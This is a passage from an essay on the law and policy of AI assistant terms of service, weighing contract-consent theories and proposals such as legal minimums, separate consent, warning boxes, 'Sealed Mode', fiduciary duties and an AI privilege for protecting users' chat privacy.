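Of these outcomes, only the privilege for what she tells her lawyer is well settled. It is also widely accepted, even among critics of *Heppner*, that a chatbot can't be her lawyer, but no appeals court is known to have ruled on the question. It is untested whether better contract terms would preserve the confidentiality of something she learned from her lawyer and then typed into an assistant herself. Whether her employer could use her chat against her in court is also unclear, and may depend on the employer's workplace policy and on state law.

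### The price of a human helper

Curl and Kshirsagar object that *Heppner* makes confidentiality depend on money, because only some clients can afford a human helper instead of an AI tool. They give these US rates:

| Human helper | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Interpreter in a legal setting | $50–$150 an hour |
| Legal translation | $0.20–$0.40 a word |
| Paralegal | $100–$200 an hour |
| Forensic accountant | $300–$500 an hour |

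At these rates, translating a 5,000-word contract costs $1,000 to $2,000. An AI assistant can do it for free or as part of a cheap subscription.

The comparison leaves out quality. A professional interpreter is accountable for mistakes in a way that ChatGPT isn't, and part of the fee pays for that. But without ChatGPT, many people who can't afford an interpreter would have no help, and they are the ones who risk losing the privilege. They can't easily avoid that risk by buying a better plan, because Anthropic's commercial terms are "not for consumer use" and zero data retention depends on approval or a separate agreement. The American Bar Association advises lawyers on how to choose a tool, but clients who pick one at home get no such advice.

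Most people use the plans with weaker terms. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and about 50 million consumer subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every 18 weekly users. Any argument based on the terms of business plans therefore leaves out most users. The figures don't show that free users are poor, since plenty of people with money don't need a subscription.

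### Why the terms differ

AI companies have good reasons to treat some customers differently. A bank or hospital has legal duties to the people whose records it holds. It may have to tell its own customers which vendors handle their data, and rules may restrict who can see certain files. It couldn't lawfully use an assistant on consumer terms for much of its work. When Anthropic protects the bank's prompts, it also protects the bank's customers, who never signed up for Claude.

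Free services also need funding. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) defends its ads as a way to support free and low-cost access. A student who would never pay for Plus may reasonably prefer a good assistant with ads to a poor one without them.

These reasons explain ads on the free plan much better than they explain training on paid ones. A Claude Max subscriber already pays, and turning off training by default for paid accounts would not require separate storage or a negotiated contract. The company would lose training data, which may be reason enough commercially, but it means subscribers supply their conversations on top of the fee. The banks that worked with Anthropic on its safeguards also had bargaining power that individual subscribers lack. Price is not the main difference between business and consumer protections, since Anthropic doesn't charge for those safeguards,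 though customers still pay their own cloud providers.

Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* proposes giving consumers terms closer to those businesses get when they discuss sensitive subjects such as health. In this "Sealed Mode", the company would not train on conversations or use them for ads, would delete them quickly and would let staff see them only in exceptional cases. He cites Apple's system for processing AI requests on servers that keep no user data as evidence that this is technically possible. The proposal would help with sensitive subjects without giving every free conversation the privacy a business customer gets.

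### "Consent or pay" in Europe

European regulators have considered how far a company may charge for privacy. In a "consent or pay" model, users either consent to advertising based on their behaviour or pay for a version without it. The European Data Protection Board advised in April 2024 that large online platforms offering only those two choices will usually fail to obtain valid consent, because consent must be freely given. It recommended also offering a free option without behavioural advertising. A year later, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for offering only two choices on Facebook and Instagram, under a separate law for the largest digital platforms.

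OpenAI seems to have taken this into account in its European design. Besides the paid plans, its policy describes a choice between personalised ads, generic ads, and a free version with no ads but tighter limits. Someone who refuses personalisation can therefore keep using the free service.

Doubt remains about the generic ads, which OpenAI selects partly from "the context of the current chat", relying on its legitimate interests instead of consent. This is a modest intrusion when someone asks for a pasta recipe, but it may feel more serious to someone who has spent half an hour describing their marriage. No regulator is known to have decided whether contextual advertising in a private conversation needs consent.

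The "consent or pay" rule hardly affects OpenAI's training, because OpenAI doesn't rely on consent for it and lets users opt out for free. Gemini comes closer to "consent or pay", because users who opt out give up their chat history, though they pay no money.

### California's rule against penalties

Under California's consumer privacy law, a company may not refuse people service, charge them more or give them a worse product because they used their rights under that law. It may vary price or quality if the difference reasonably reflects the value of the person's data to the company.

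The protection depends on which rights the law grants. For example, Californians can stop a company from sharing their data for advertising on other sites. OpenAI acknowledges that its sharing with marketing partners can count as this kind of advertising under some state laws. It therefore could not lower a Californian's message limits for opting out, unless it could justify the difference by the data's value.

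Refusing all ads inside ChatGPT is probably not one of these rights, so OpenAI can probably give fewer messages to free users who choose the version without ads. The law also gives people no general right to stop a company from training its own models on chats it already holds, although they can ask the company to delete those chats. A company that made its assistant slower for everyone who opted out of training might therefore not break this rule. The rule would also be hard to use against a default that differs by plan. If marketing tracking starts switched on for free users and off for Plus subscribers, a free user who never finds the setting hasn't exercised any right, so the company isn't penalising them for exercising one.

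## Should terms settle what users may expect, and what could replace them?

Serious defenders of unread terms argue that people can sensibly agree to a document they haven't opened, and that customers would be worse off if the law stopped them from doing so. If they are right, an AI company can hold users to its terms on training, disclosure and behaviour, however few users open the page.

### Agreeing to an unread document

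In *Consenting to Form Contracts*, Georgetown law professor Randy Barnett (2002) traces much of the hostility towards standard forms to the idea that a contract is a promise. People can hardly promise to do things they have never heard of, so on that view an unread clause looks like a sham. Barnett thinks contracts rest instead on each side openly showing that it intends to be legally bound, which a person can do without knowing every detail. Ben-Shahar (2008), in *The Myth of the ‘Opportunity to Read’ in Contract Law*, notes that Barnett compares this kind of assent to a soldier's agreement to obey future orders.

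Barnett (2011), in *Contract is Not Promise; Contract is Consent*, adds a practical reason to judge agreement by outward signs. If private doubts counted, someone could keep a contract while it suited her and then, when it no longer did, produce evidence that she had never meant to agree.

Under Barnett's theory, fraud and duress can defeat consent, and he accepts that judges may examine some terms in standard forms more strictly than in a negotiated contract. Public Citizen's *Ching Paper* describes a range of scholarly views on what a click covers, and even the one most favourable to companies is that "we consent to everything but the radically unexpected". Few people would be shocked that an AI company bans fraud or caps its liability. The dispute is about clauses that do surprise people, and Barnett's theory doesn't settle whether a click covers those.

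His account of background rules helps users more than his defence of forms suggests. When a contract doesn't mention an issue, he wants the law to supply the rule that an unsophisticated party would expect. A company can write a different rule into the contract, and he argues that doing so puts the customer on notice of something unusual. But a clause can't put customers on notice if it sits on a page that only one or two shoppers in a thousand open. By his own reasoning, a surprising clause should count only if the company puts it where users will notice it.

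*Defending Form Contract Consent* defends the click more broadly, arguing that signing without reading is a reasonable decision and that consumers themselves now accept that a signature or click covers everything. There is some evidence for this. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, suggests that experiments by Demaree-Cotton and Sommers help to explain why judges hold people to terms they could have read but didn't. But experiments by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers suggest that a person can accept that a clause binds her without having expected it. *Defending Form Contract Consent* itself would rely on other tools, such as statutes, to protect people from unfair terms.

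### One public text

A company with hundreds of millions of users can't reach a separate understanding with each of them. Barnett argues that people can avoid disputes only if they can find out the limits of their rights, and a published text lets them do so. Publication also lets outsiders check the company. Researchers could compare the training defaults of six developers only because the developers had published them.

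Abolishing written terms wouldn't leave users with a simple deal, either. In *Regulation Through Boilerplate*, Ben-Shahar (2014) gives the example of Sally, who buys John's bicycle for $120 under a one-sentence agreement. If the wheel falls off, their rights depend on legal rules that neither of them has read. The rules on warranties alone fill 325 pages of a standard treatise, while a printed warranty clause might take a paragraph.

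These are good reasons to publish terms, but weaker reasons to let them define what users may expect. OpenAI's privacy policy has changed about every ten weeks, and the Stanford researchers needed six documents to work out its practices, so the text is neither very stable nor in one place. A judge can also hold a company to the promises in its published terms without holding users to every surprising clause. European law on digital services already does something similar with advertising. Warranty law has the advantage that John didn't write it, though Sally may know nothing about it.

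### Do harsher terms make the service cheaper?

Omri Ben-Shahar, who later helped draft the new Restatement of Consumer Contracts, argues mainly from price. Harsh terms save companies money, and some of the saving reaches customers. Many people buy non-refundable air tickets because they cost less, and he sees no reason why they shouldn't also want weaker legal rights at a lower price. In his 2008 paper, he adds that generous rights tend to benefit the few customers who know how to use them, such as those who hire lawyers, while everyone pays for them.

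On this argument, a user gains from a term if the savings the company passes on, through lower prices or a better service, are worth more to her than the privacy or rights she loses. Suppose a term that lets the company train on conversations saves it $2 per user each month, and it passes on half. A user who would pay at most 20 cents a month to keep her conversations out of training gains from the term, but one who would pay $10 loses. Ben-Shahar accepts that people differ in this way and that ideally they would choose for themselves. Where a company can offer only one package, he wants it to match what most customers prefer.

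This is a strong argument for capping liability, because a free ChatGPT might not exist if OpenAI owed full damages for every wrong answer. It is a weaker argument for training on users' conversations, because most companies already let users opt out at no extra charge. If this training funded a large discount, we might expect a company to charge people who opt out, but only Gemini comes close, by taking away their chat history. Companies may be able to afford free opt-outs because so few people use them. In that case, the saving comes from people who haven't made a choice, so it is weak evidence of what most of them prefer.

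### Private rules in place of public ones

Law professor Margaret Jane Radin objects to more than people's ignorance of the terms. *Boilerplate* (Radin, 2013) argues that companies damage the idea of agreement when they delete people's rights without real consent and call the result a contract. It argues that they also damage democracy by replacing "the law of the state with the 'law' of the firm". Corporate Crime Reporter's *Margaret Jane Radin on Boilerplate and the Rule of Law* gives the example of parents dropping their children at summer camp, where the director asks them to sign away the right, granted by a legislature or court, to sue over an injury.

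Another of Radin's examples, which Ben-Shahar recounts, is closer to AI training. A hospital removed tissue from a patient and used it to develop a profitable therapy without telling him. Someone who asks Claude about a divorce also provides material for one purpose, and a company may use it to make something else. Unlike the hospital, Anthropic tells its users, in a document and on a screen that many people click past.

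Radin would have judges disregard boilerplate entirely and apply the background law. She also proposes a new civil wrong that would make companies pay damages for deliberately stripping people of basic rights. She considers privacy a candidate for a right that nobody can sign away.

Radin's argument works better against some of an AI company's clauses than others. An arbitration clause with a ban on class actions takes away rights that users would otherwise have by law. Crossing out a training clause might do little for an American user, who has no general right against such training. The EU does grant such rights, and a company can't remove them by contract. Radin's remedy therefore depends on legislatures having already given users rights to protect.

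### Text that never joined the agreement

In *Pseudo-Contract and Shared Meaning Analysis* (2019), Robin Kar and Radin instead ask whether the boilerplate ever became part of the contract. According to the University of Illinois's summary, they argue that contract law used to enforce what people had actually agreed to and commonly understood, and that treating all boilerplate as part of the contract has required a series of improvised repairs. They compare these repairs to the extra circles that medieval astronomers added to their models of the heavens. They call this gradual change, which has altered what lawyers mean by assent, a "paradigm slip", as Nancy Kim explains in her Jotwell review.

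Their alternative is to work out what meaning the two sides shared, given how people really communicate when they make this kind of contract. Kar and Yu apply the same test to privacy policies in *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*. Under this test, a person who signed up for Claude after reading "Privacy-first AI" probably shared with Anthropic an understanding that Claude would answer her questions and that she wouldn't use it for crime. That understanding would not include a training clause she never opened, but it might include a training switch in a pop-up if the pop-up was clear enough for Anthropic to fairly assume she had understood it.

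This fits the evidence on reading much better than a rule that every linked clause counts. It also leaves a lot undecided, because users and AI companies share almost no understanding of most of what a contract covers, such as which country's law applies. If only shared meaning counts, judges would have to supply the rest, and companies might be unable to rely on sensible clauses that nobody discusses. Todd Rakoff, the critic of contracts of adhesion, and Judge Jed Rakoff, who later decided *Heppner*, wrote one of several replies to the article.

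Judge Rakoff's record shows how much the treatment of unread text can vary. In 2016 he refused to hold an Uber customer to terms linked on a sign-up screen because the man had not had reasonable notice of them. An appeals court reversed him the next year. In *Heppner* he did not consider the sign-up screen.

### The circle

If a company's announcement determines what users can reasonably expect, the company can make any practice reasonable by announcing it. For example, it could write in its terms that it will share conversations with advertisers. A court would then treat users as expecting this because they could have read it, and they would have no ground for complaint, whether or not the practice is acceptable.

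The Supreme Court saw the same problem in *Smith v. Maryland*, its 1979 ruling on dialled numbers. In a footnote, the justices imagined the government announcing on national television that it would enter homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, so the justices thought a court would have to ask what people are entitled to expect instead of what they do expect.

There is evidence that people's actual expectations are harder to change than this argument assumes. In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court ruled that police normally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Expectations of privacy rose slightly and soon fell back. If a famous ruling has so little effect, a revised privacy policy probably has less. The circle can still work quickly where courts presume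 that everybody has read the policy, because nobody's actual expectations have to change. It works much more slowly where somebody has to prove what users thought.

A test can avoid circularity if it uses a standard that the company doesn't write. That could be a statute, a survey of what users believed before they saw the terms, or the norms of the setting in which they shared the information. Surveys are the least secure of these, since expectations may fall if every company adopts the same practice.

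### A better chance to read

Ben-Shahar thinks it is useless to give people larger type, simpler words and more time to read the terms. His version of Microsoft's Windows XP licence ran to 4,000 words, and the clause on remedies came after 16 paragraphs, in a sentence of 186 words. Even if a clause is in plain English, a reader can't judge whether it is bad without knowing what the law would provide without it, how often the problem it covers arises, and how much it lowers the price. Even a lawyer might struggle to put a value on an arbitration clause.

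He also thinks a formal chance to read can harm customers, because once the law presumes they agreed to any terms they could have read, it has less reason to protect them in other ways. The Grok rulings support this worry, since xAI can fix its grey type without changing its terms.

Ben-Shahar suggests that someone else should read the terms for users. Experts could rate contracts, or companies could put a standard label on them, like the nutrition facts on food. A rating such as "trains on chats by default" would help a person choose between assistants, but less so when nearly all of them would get the same one. Ratings also leave the company free to write whatever terms it likes.

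### Legal minimums

A legislature can set a rule that no contract may change. California's consumer privacy law voids any contract term that waives the rights it grants. In 2016, Congress voided one type of clause, standard terms that forbid customers to post honest reviews. Both laws protect users without requiring them to read or click anything.

Some US states have begun to do this for chatbots. Since May 2025, Utah has barred companies that offer mental health chatbots from selling or sharing what users type, or using it to target advertising, with narrow exceptions. The law probably doesn't cover general assistants, because it applies to products that people would reasonably believe offer therapy. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, sets a minimum for behaviour by requiring operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.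 People injured by a violation can sue. In the EU, the pending Digital Omnibus may instead loosen limits on using people's data for training.

Ben-Shahar objects that a minimum forces everyone to buy the same protection. It may raise prices and push out people who would have preferred a cheaper service with fewer rights. He points to a proposed European sales law with 81 mandatory rules, more than most buyers would want to pay for. The evidence from AI companies in Europe is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic operate there under stricter law and with better consumer terms, so the minimums haven't driven them out. But Meta delayed its assistant in Europe for months after regulators raised concerns about training.

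Legal minimums work well for protections that nearly everyone would want, such as a ban on reusing old conversations without telling users. They work less well for AI training in general, because some people are happy to contribute their conversations. Lawmakers also have to foresee a practice to set a minimum for it, and AI companies invent new practices faster than most legislatures can respond.

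### Separate consent to surprising uses

A second option is to let the standard terms cover ordinary matters and make the company ask separately about anything unexpected. Under California's privacy regulations, for example, a company may use personal data in ways that consumers would reasonably expect but needs consent for other uses. The regulations give the example of a flashlight app, whose users wouldn't expect it to collect their location.

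One factor in the Californian test is how clearly and prominently the company disclosed the purpose. This makes the test somewhat circular too, because a good enough notice can make a use expected, so that the company no longer has to ask for consent. A notice that people actually see is still much better than a sentence in a policy.

Ben-Shahar warns against relying on consent. Medical consent forms, which reformers hold up as the model, have the same faults as boilerplate, and most patients don't read them. People taking out a home loan in the United States may receive more than 50 disclosures at the closing, so even an excellent one gets lost. Cookie banners have the same effect in Europe.

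The panel that Nezhad and colleagues tried out is some evidence that asking at the right moment helps, whereas the simplified notices that Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested changed nothing. A prompt is most likely to work if it is rare, concerns one decision and appears when the person can still act on it. It also has to give people a real option to refuse, because a prompt that locks them out of months of saved work unless they accept is still a contract of adhesion.

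### Warning only about mistakes

In *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2013), Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz of Yale propose basing disclosure on what customers get wrong about their contracts. They use "term optimism" to describe customers expecting better terms than they get. Under their proposal, large sellers would have to survey customers periodically about what they believe the contract contains.

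The results would determine which terms the seller could enforce. A term at least as good as the median customer expects would bind even if buried in the fine print. The seller could enforce a worse term only by putting it in a warning box with a standard government border. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* explains that the seller must keep expected terms out of the box and list the unexpected ones in order of importance to consumers. Otherwise companies would warn about everything, and the box would become another unread document.

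For an AI assistant, this would replace thousands of words with perhaps four or five lines. A company with millions of users can easily afford the surveys. Someone would have to check the survey questions, because a company could make a practice look familiar by describing it vaguely.

Researchers have already shown that such questions can be answered. Turow and colleagues found a common mistake about health apps, of the kind the warning box is meant to correct. There is no evidence yet that a warning box on an AI assistant would correct the mistake, and the simplification experiments give reason to doubt that it would.

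The proposal's larger weakness is that it measures what users predict a company will do. If 60% of users already believe that the company trains on their chats, the company need not warn the other 40% or ask whether the 60% approve. Companies would therefore owe users fewer warnings as users grew more cynical. In the Consumer Reports survey cited by Christakis, 45% of respondents thought chatbot companies should never store health information, but this normative view would not affect the contents of the box.

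### Sealed Mode

Christakis wants to change how the service works instead of how companies describe it. Today's protections are mostly promises, which a company can revise. In the Sealed Mode he proposes for sensitive subjects such as health, technical limits would back up the promises not to use conversations for training or advertising. Staff could access conversations only for a specific reason and a limited time, and the system would keep a record of that access that nobody could alter.

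Sealed Mode would differ from the temporary or "incognito" chats that several assistants offer. A temporary chat mostly disappears from the user's history, and the assistant forgets it. Someone with a long illness may want the assistant to remember last month's symptoms without that information reaching other chats or the company's staff. For these conversations, Sealed Mode would keep a separate memory that the user could view and delete.

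Besides Apple's servers, Christakis cites a similar system that Meta describes for WhatsApp, meant to stop even Meta from reading the messages. These examples are evidence that the engineering is feasible. They don't show how people would use a sealed lane in a chatbot, and Christakis says his recommendations need testing. He insists that outsiders must be able to verify that the lane is really sealed, but leaves open who would check, with options ranging from the companies themselves to data protection authorities.

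One drawback is reduced safety, because a company that can't look at conversations will find it harder to notice that its assistant is giving dangerous medical advice. Christakis allows narrow exceptions for this, but each exception weakens the seal. People also don't sort their conversations by topic in advance. A request for a recipe can turn into a discussion of an eating disorder, and by then half of the conversation is in the ordinary chat.

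### Duties of loyalty

The law treats doctors and lawyers as fiduciaries, so they may not use what clients tell them against those clients, even if the paperwork would allow it. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), by Yale law professor Jack Balkin, proposes similar duties for some online companies, because users depend on them, can't see what they do and have to trust them with personal information. These duties would be narrower than a doctor's, but they would still forbid a company from inviting users' trust and then betraying it.

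The description fits AI assistants better than it fitted the social networks of 2016. Christakis quotes Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study of privacy policies, as telling a House subcommittee in November 2025 that general-purpose chatbots have "no fiduciary or professional responsibility" to put users' well-being above the business model.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object that the duty would conflict with directors' existing duties to shareholders and with how these companies earn money. They argue that a company whose advertising business depends on watching its users can't be loyal to them without giving up that business. The duty would either be weak enough to permit the surveillance or amount to a ban, which lawmakers should write openly. Khan and Pozen also fear that talk of loyalty would distract from the companies' market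 power. Balkin has replied that duties to shareholders never entitle a company to break the law, so a legal duty to users would come first.

His reply deals with the formal conflict but not the vagueness. Nobody can say in advance whether training on a conversation about a divorce is disloyal if it makes the assistant better for everyone, including the person divorcing. Judges would have to work that out over many years of lawsuits. Loyalty would be easier for a subscription service with no advertising than for ChatGPT's free plan, although subscribers' conversations are also valuable for training.

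Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Data Care Act in 2018, which would have given online companies duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. He reintroduced it in later sessions of Congress, most recently in 2023, but no version became law. As a result, there is hardly any experience of applying such duties to online companies, although they have a long history in medicine and law.

### A privilege for AI conversations

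None of these proposals would necessarily have helped Bradley Heppner, whose adversary was the government. Sam Altman argued in July 2025 that conversations with an AI should be protected like conversations with a therapist. In March 2026, Christakis still described an "AI privilege" as something industry leaders had floated.

Congress or a state legislature could create a privilege for conversations with AI assistants. Federal judges can also recognise new privileges, as the Supreme Court did for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). But Judge Rakoff insisted in *Heppner* on a trusting human relationship, which suggests that judges won't soon recognise a privilege for conversations with a machine. Lawmakers would have to weigh the loss of evidence, since a chat log may be the best proof of a planned crime.

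They would also have to deal with the terms, because a privilege normally requires confidentiality. If a company's policy lets staff read chats, the other side can easily argue that the chats weren't confidential. The statute could provide that the company's own access doesn't end the protection. Christakis thinks companies should first improve how they handle chats themselves, because a company can't credibly ask courts to stay out of conversations that it treats as available for reuse.

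### One clause under all five

A rule like Anthropic's exception for rated chats would surprise many people. Christakis found that on at least two assistants, a single thumbs up or thumbs down allows the entire conversation to be used for training, even if the user has opted out, and no warning appears when the user gives the rating.

Suppose a woman turns training off and then spends a week asking such an assistant about her biopsy results. One answer calms her, and she clicks thumbs up. Under current American contract law, the clause probably binds her if the sign-up screen gave proper notice of the terms.

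| Replacement | Can the company train on the conversation? | When it protects her | Main weakness here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | No, if the law makes an opt-out cover rated chats | Before she signs up | Lawmakers must have thought of rated chats |
| Separate consent | Only if she agrees when she clicks | At the click | She may accept without thinking |
| Ayres and Schwartz's warning | Yes, if the warning box mentions it | At sign-up | She may have forgotten it by the time she clicks |
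| Sealed Mode | No, apart from narrow safety exceptions | When she opens a sealed chat | No help if she used an ordinary chat |
| Duty of loyalty | Probably not, but a judge would decide | After a lawsuit | She may never find out |

The warning box works worst for this clause, although it was designed for this sort of surprise. The survey would have to question people who had opted out, since the median user may never have thought about how ratings affect a setting they haven't touched. Even if the survey were perfect, the warning would appear on the sign-up page, months before the user clicks a rating.

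Separate consent works best here because the decision is small and the company can ask when the user rates an answer. A line under the thumb button could let the user send either the rating alone or the whole conversation. Adding it would cost almost nothing and interrupt only people who rate answers, and the company would learn which of them are willing to share. A company has little reason to add the line voluntarily if it gets more data by not asking, so a legal minimum would probably have to require it.

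The loyalty duty is a clumsy remedy for this clause, because the user would have to discover the training and then sue over it. It would be more useful against future clauses that lawmakers and surveys haven't covered. For example, a judge could still consider whether a company that lets users switch a setting off may treat a thank-you as permission to switch it back on.
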